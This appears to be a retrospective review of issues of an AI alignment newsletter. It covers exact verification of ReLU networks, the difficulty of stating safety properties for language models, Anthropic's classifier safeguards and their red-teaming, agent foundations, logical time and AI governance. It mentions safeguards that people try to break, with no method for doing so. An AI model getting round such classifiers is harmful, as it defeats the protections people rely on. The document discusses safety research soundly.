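ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

If z is always positive or always negative for the inputs under study, the unit behaves like a linear function. If z could have either sign, the solver has to consider both cases. Ten such units can produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty more than a million.

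Suppose a unit has two input pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first pixel, x₁, then lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second, x₂, in [0.1, 0.3]. With weights of 1 and −1, the unit computes z = x₁ − x₂ + b, where b is a fixed number called the bias.

- With b = 0, the smallest possible z is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The unit is always on, and the solver needs no branch.
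- With b = −0.3, the range becomes [−0.2, 0.2]. The unit may be on or off, and the solver must branch.

Earlier verification papers in the newsletter simplified the problem to save time, which meant they could fail to certify a network that was safe. Xiao and colleagues kept the exact calculation and changed the network to suit it. They began with MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

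| Change to the network | Effect on the solver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize large weights in training, then set small ones to zero | Fewer connections to consider | About a hundredfold, to 11 seconds per image on average |
| Replace units that are almost always on or off with linear ones | Fewer branches | About twofold |
| Add a "ReLU stability" term to the training loss | Fewer units that can switch | A further 4 to 13 times |

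At the top of that last range, the average time comes down to roughly half a second.

The training loss is the number that training tries to make small. For each unit, Xiao and colleagues estimated the lowest and highest possible values of z, here l and u, and added a term of the form

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The term is lower when l and u have the same sign, because their product is then positive. In the example, the stable unit has l·u = 0.05 and contributes about −0.78, while the unstable one has l·u = −0.04 and contributes about −0.74. Training therefore pushes units away from the point where they switch.

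The estimates come from interval arithmetic, which computes ranges through the network one layer at a time. It is fast, but its ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units both copy the first pixel and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that the copies are equal, so it gives [−0.2, 0.2]. The method can therefore treat a stable unit as unstable, but never the reverse. The final proof does not depend on these estimates because the exact solver does the checking.

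Xiao and colleagues also tried larger changes on MNIST and two sizes of change on CIFAR-10. Verification became faster in every case. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same on MNIST but fell on CIFAR-10. The method plausibly caused this drop, because a network can't represent complicated patterns without some units that switch.

Shah first criticized the paper for not reporting how often the solver ran out of time. Suppose the solver proves 60 images out of 100 safe, finds attacks on 25 and times out on 15. The "provable accuracy" is 60 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 75. Shah suspected that the new training term raised provable accuracy mainly by reducing timeouts, and that the networks were no better at resisting attacks. Other methods proved more images safe on CIFAR-10 even though they were less exact. Without the number of timeouts, a reader couldn't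 tell whether the solver was too slow or the training had made the network worse. The criticism is fair, since an exact method is much less appealing if it often fails to finish.

Shah's other criticism applied to the whole field. A solver needs a precise statement of what to prove. This is easy to write for small changes, where the answer must stay the same whenever no pixel changes by more than ε. For the bird-and-bicycle contest, the statement would have to cover every picture that all the human judges would call a bird, and nobody knows how to specify that set formally. Shah thought finding ways to state such properties mattered more than proving the simple ones faster.

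Verifiers have since improved a great deal. The α,β-CROWN program, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, combines quick estimates of each unit's range with branching on the units that can still switch. Stating the right property to verify is still a problem, and language models make it harder. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini asked what mathematical function could detect that a model had broken the rule never to explain how to build a bomb. He said he could check a defence for an image classifier in two days, but did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

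One way around this is to write the rules in ordinary language. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the software developer Willison (2025) drew attention to an Anthropic system based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic uses the list to generate artificial examples, then trains classifiers on them to guard a language model. Developers can revise the list when a new threat appears. This method gives no proof that an attack will fail, so Anthropic had people spend thousands of hours trying to break the system.

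## Which research to do: rationality, agent foundations and AI governance

The machine-learning papers in these issues concern systems that engineers could already build and test. MIRI was working out mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and choose, hoping to learn about AI that nobody had built yet. In his essay on realism about rationality, Ngo explained why he doubted this would help.

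### Momentum or fitness

A moral realist believes there is one true morality, even if nobody has found it yet. Ngo thought many people in the LessWrong community similarly believed that there was one correct way to be rational or intelligent, which researchers could hope to discover.

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and fitness. Momentum has a simple, exact definition, mass times velocity. Fitness, in biology, is roughly how well an organism is equipped to survive and reproduce. The concept is useful, but nobody can write a formula for an elephant's fitness, because it depends on too many details of elephants and the places they live. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness.

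He thought several beliefs tended to come with the realist attitude:

- A simple and powerful theory can describe intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory, a rule for choosing well in any situation.
- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, much as in mathematics.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even when they do no visible harm.

The usual argument for the last belief is the "money pump". Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. Ngo doubted that this argument applies to people who notice such traps and refuse the trades. They lose nothing, so it is unclear why they should make their preferences consistent.

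If intelligence is like fitness, an AI's behaviour will depend on the details of how engineers built and trained it, and a theory of ideal agents will be little help in understanding it. Ngo was sceptical of agent foundations for this reason.

Shah recognized the attitude as a source of many of his own disagreements, but distinguished two versions of it. A realist could expect a simple correct theory for agents with unlimited computing power, or for agents with limited computing power. AIXI, a formula by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a candidate for the unlimited case. It describes an agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and plans accordingly, which no real machine could do. A real machine has to take shortcuts, and there may be no simple theory of good shortcuts. Shah guessed that almost all realists believed only in a simple theory for unlimited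 computing power.

He also worried about who joins the field. Many people, including Shah, came to AI safety through utilitarianism and the argument that extinction would waste an astronomical number of future lives. He thought such arguments rested on a realist view of preferences. If no correct theory of rationality exists, the people most likely to see this may never want to work on alignment, so researchers in the field may never find out.

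Ngo was an exception, and so was Armstrong, who commented under the issue that, for human values at least, he was looking for an adequate solution rather than the one correct answer. But two exceptions don't show that the field was balanced, because Shah was worried about people who never entered it, and they wouldn't appear in the comments.

### The case for agent foundations

A week earlier, #24 had summarized a defence of MIRI's research by Rob Bensinger, who worked there. Bensinger argued that an advanced AI should be a good reasoner, and that researchers were still confused about what good reasoning is. If they stayed confused, he argued, they would find it much harder to build an AI they could understand, or to fix one that went wrong. He compared the work to discovering Newton's law of gravitation, which engineers need before they can design a rocket.

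Shah found this reasonable but thought that the first powerful AI systems might not resemble the reasoners MIRI studied, and that the problem might be too hard to solve before those systems arrived. He expected the first powerful systems to be only somewhat more capable than people, which would let researchers make them safe by working directly on machine learning. Those systems could then help with agent foundations before anyone built something much stronger. He suspected that this was his main disagreement with MIRI. The disagreement is about timing, and someone could agree with Shah and still be a complete realist about rationality.

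Demski made a related point when he reviewed Ngo's essay for LessWrong. He did not think realism divided him from the sceptics. He saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum, and still thought the research important, just as biologists study fitness without first settling how real it is. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, objected to the comparison itself. She argued that biologists and economists build successful mathematical models around loose concepts such as fitness and demand, so a theory can be useful even if the concept it describes is not exact.

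In an earlier exchange, Kosoy had argued that a theory could describe what intelligent agents have in common, while individual agents differ in their values, their surroundings and the flaws in their design. Ngo found this partly persuasive, but replied that most human reasoning consists of linking vague concepts and spotting useful patterns, and that nobody was close to formalizing this.

Demski and Kosoy showed that a concept like fitness can support a real science. Shah replied to Demski that the theory's precision still matters if engineers are going to build on it. Small errors in a loose theory grow with each step of reasoning, and Bensinger's rocket engineers needed exact equations. A looser theory might still serve the more modest aim of warning them about a kind of failure they had not thought of.

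The argument was hard to settle partly because people disagreed about its subject, as *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on a personal wiki, points out. In 2020 Ngo restated the question as how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He made a similar point in a series of written debates with Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in late 2021, arguing that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on an abstract picture of AI improving itself. He also asked what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions.

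Ngo has since changed his position "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the realism he had criticized. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", meaning that they apply to agents of any size, so evidence about economies and governments could help researchers understand AI. MIRI searched more narrowly, looking for those principles mainly in mathematics and philosophy.

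### What counts as an agent

Two works in #22 asked how to tell whether something is an agent at all. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations of a figure moving around a gridworld. It might be an agent heading for a particular place, or a device reacting to the square in front of it and its own last move. They gave the explanations equal odds at the start and updated on the figure's movements:

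P(agent | movements) = P(movements | agent) / [P(movements | agent) + P(movements | device)]

If the movements are ten times as likely for an agent, the probability of an agent is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The method gave the intuitive answer in the hand-made examples.

Shah noticed a problem with an extension they discussed, in which a "device" could be any computer program and simpler programs started with better odds. Suppose an agent takes the best step 90 percent of the time. An explanation that treats its mistakes as random loses about 0.47 bits of accuracy per step. A program that reproduces every step, mistakes included, might take 100 more bits to describe, but those bits count only once. After about 213 steps, the program is the better explanation, and the method classifies the agent as a device. No real agent is perfect, so with enough data the method would classify every real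 agent as a device.

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* argued against defining an optimizer as something that makes some quantity higher than it would otherwise be. By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, and a liver optimizes for its owner's bank balance, since a person without a liver couldn't earn money. Filan wanted a definition that would let engineers inspect an AI's program for optimization before they ran it.

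Shah preferred to treat "agent" and "optimizer" as models that people use to predict behaviour. For him, the bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizer because the model predicts its behaviour badly. A cap lying on a table does nothing to keep water in a bottle. The test for an AI would be whether treating it as pursuing a goal predicts what it does in new situations. This is close to Ngo's position, since it needs no single true definition of agency.

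Shah relied on the same flexibility in #24 when he answered Armstrong's objection to iterated amplification, a proposal by Christiano. In this proposal, a person works with several copies of an AI, engineers train a new AI to imitate the combined result, and the process repeats. Armstrong objected that each AI must both behave well and judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, and the successor must do the same for the next one. He suspected that the first AI would need nearly all of human values built in. Shah agreed that this would follow if each AI maximized a simple utility function. But he thought an early AI might instead be uncertain about what people want and keep asking them. The AIs could then stay aligned for many rounds, he thought, though he had no strong sense of what would happen.

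### Logical time

Demski's post in #25, *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, starts from the idea of "logical causation". Suppose B predicts A's choice by running a copy of A's program, and acts on the prediction before A chooses. A's choice can't physically affect what B has already done, but both depend on the result of the same computation, so in a sense A's choice explains B's. Functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers developed, tells an agent to take account of logical causation as well as ordinary causation.

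Logical time is an informal way to track which computations influence which. If computation B uses the result of computation A, B comes later. Ngo's summary gives the example of a chess player who decides against moving a bishop after seeing that the move would lead to checkmate. The checkmate never happens on the board, but it comes before the decision in logical time. One simple way to measure logical time is by the length of mathematical proofs, with facts that have shorter proofs coming earlier. Ngo reported that it was surprisingly hard to find a case where this measure fails badly.

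Demski used the idea to reinterpret games that people play only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns more points in a single game, but in a repeated game a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

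A game could be played in a series of versions, each allowing slightly more time to think. A player with ten units of thinking time can work out what the opponent would do with nine, much as if it had watched an earlier round. If both players cooperate in the shortest version and then copy each other's choice from the next-shorter version, they cooperate in every version. A player known to defect at every length gets a payoff of only 1 in the ten-unit game.

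This example has a gap, because a player who cooperates at every shorter length and defects only at ten still gets 5, since the opponent is looking at nine. The same thing happens in the last round of an ordinary repeated game, so the analogy supports cooperation only if players can't treat the real game as the last round. Under the folk theorem, a result about repeated games, almost any outcome can also be stable when players care enough about the future, including endless defection as well as cooperation.

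Ngo liked logical time as an intuition but doubted that anyone could make it exact. Suppose two functions, F and G, return true or false and always give opposite answers. If a programmer defines F as "not G", F seems to come later. But the programmer could instead define G as "not F", which reverses the order without changing either function's answers. A defender could reply that agents run particular programs, and a program that calls another does depend on it. That justifies an order between B and the copy of A that B runs, but not between two agents that reach related conclusions in different ways. A general theory of logical causation would have to cover those cases too. Demski had presented logical time as an aid to intuition, so the objection applies mainly to attempts to turn it into a definition.

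### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Mennen's *When wishful thinking works*, in #23, is about another kind of loop. A placebo may be more likely to help a patient who expects it to. The patient then can't find out the chance of recovery before forming a belief about it, because the chance depends on the belief.

Suppose the chance that a cure works is the square of the patient's confidence, c. A patient who is 50 percent confident has a 25 percent chance, so that confidence is too high. A belief is consistent only if

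c = c²

which is true at 0 and at 1. A patient certain of failure is right, and so is one certain of success. The evidence can't decide between the two, so Mennen's proposal is to choose the belief with the better expected result, which is 1.

A consistent belief always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the belief. With only one belief, this is because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. Without continuity, a consistent belief may not exist. For example, if a cure works only for patients who are less than 50 percent confident, no level of confidence matches the true probability that it will work.

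The good belief in this example is consistent, but it is also hard to keep in practice. A patient who slips from certainty to 90 percent and then keeps honestly revising the estimate goes to 81 percent, then 66, then 43, and eventually towards zero. A patient who moves slightly away from the bad belief returns to it by the same process.

Mennen also applied the idea to an agent's beliefs about its own actions. Suppose an agent can choose between an action worth 10 and one worth 4, and always takes the first with whatever probability q it expects to. Every value of q is then a consistent belief, and the agent's expected score, 10q + 4(1 − q), is highest at q = 1. Choosing the best consistent belief is therefore the same as choosing the best action. With several players, the same reasoning leads to Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Shah summarized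 the post without giving an opinion.

In 2024 MIRI shifted its focus from research of this kind to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. MIRI had come to think that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments acted to slow AI development.

### Governance

The September issues listed just four works on strategy and policy: two in #22, one in #23, none in #24 and one in #25. The only highlight among them was a research agenda in #22 by Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

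*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divided the subject into three parts. The technical landscape covers what AI may be able to do, how soon, and what it will take to make it safe. Politics covers topics including how AI could affect jobs, inequality, the power of large companies and relations between countries. Ideal governance is about what institutions people would want if they could cooperate well enough to create them.

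Racing is a central concern of the second part. Two developers might both prefer to test their systems thoroughly, but each may fear that the other will skip the tests and get ahead. If being first matters enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe asked what makes such a race more likely or more dangerous, and how rivals could avoid or end one. Verification is one of the main problems, because an agreement to slow down is of little use if neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

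Shah thought the agenda was too long and broad to summarize, but he highly recommended it, even to people who planned to do mainly technical work. That was good advice, since competition can defeat a technical safeguard, as Turner later feared for impact measures. But subscribers who didn't open the agenda learned nothing about its contents. Issue #23 included a podcast with Dafoe and Jessica Cussins, who worked on AI policy at the Future of Life Institute. It covered regulation, public trust, inequality and AI races, and Shah listed these topics without comment.

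In the podcast that Ngo summarized for #25, MacAskill distinguished making AI do what people say, aligning it with human values, and aligning it with moral truth. He worried that most educated people don't believe in moral truth and so won't try hard enough to reach it. He proposed that, once the risk of extinction was close to zero, humanity should reflect for a long time before making choices on an astronomical scale, though he doubted that global competition would allow it. Ngo rejected the argument that nothing matters unless moral realism is true, but he still favoured the period of reflection, because anyone unsure which moral theory is right has a reason to delay irreversible choices.

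In #22, Gordon Worley reported from a conference on human-level AI, where he had the impression that most people had not thought deeply about safety. He wanted the field to make such thinking normal and to set up a "sink" for dangerous research. Shah agreed with the first aim and considered it one of the main benefits of his newsletter. He was less convinced by the second, because he did not know what would count as dangerous. If it meant any research that advances general AI more than long-term safety, it would cover almost all AI research. He found it easier to identify research that was dangerous in the short term, such as work with military or surveillance uses. The first prominent test involved a short-term danger. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, mainly for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text.
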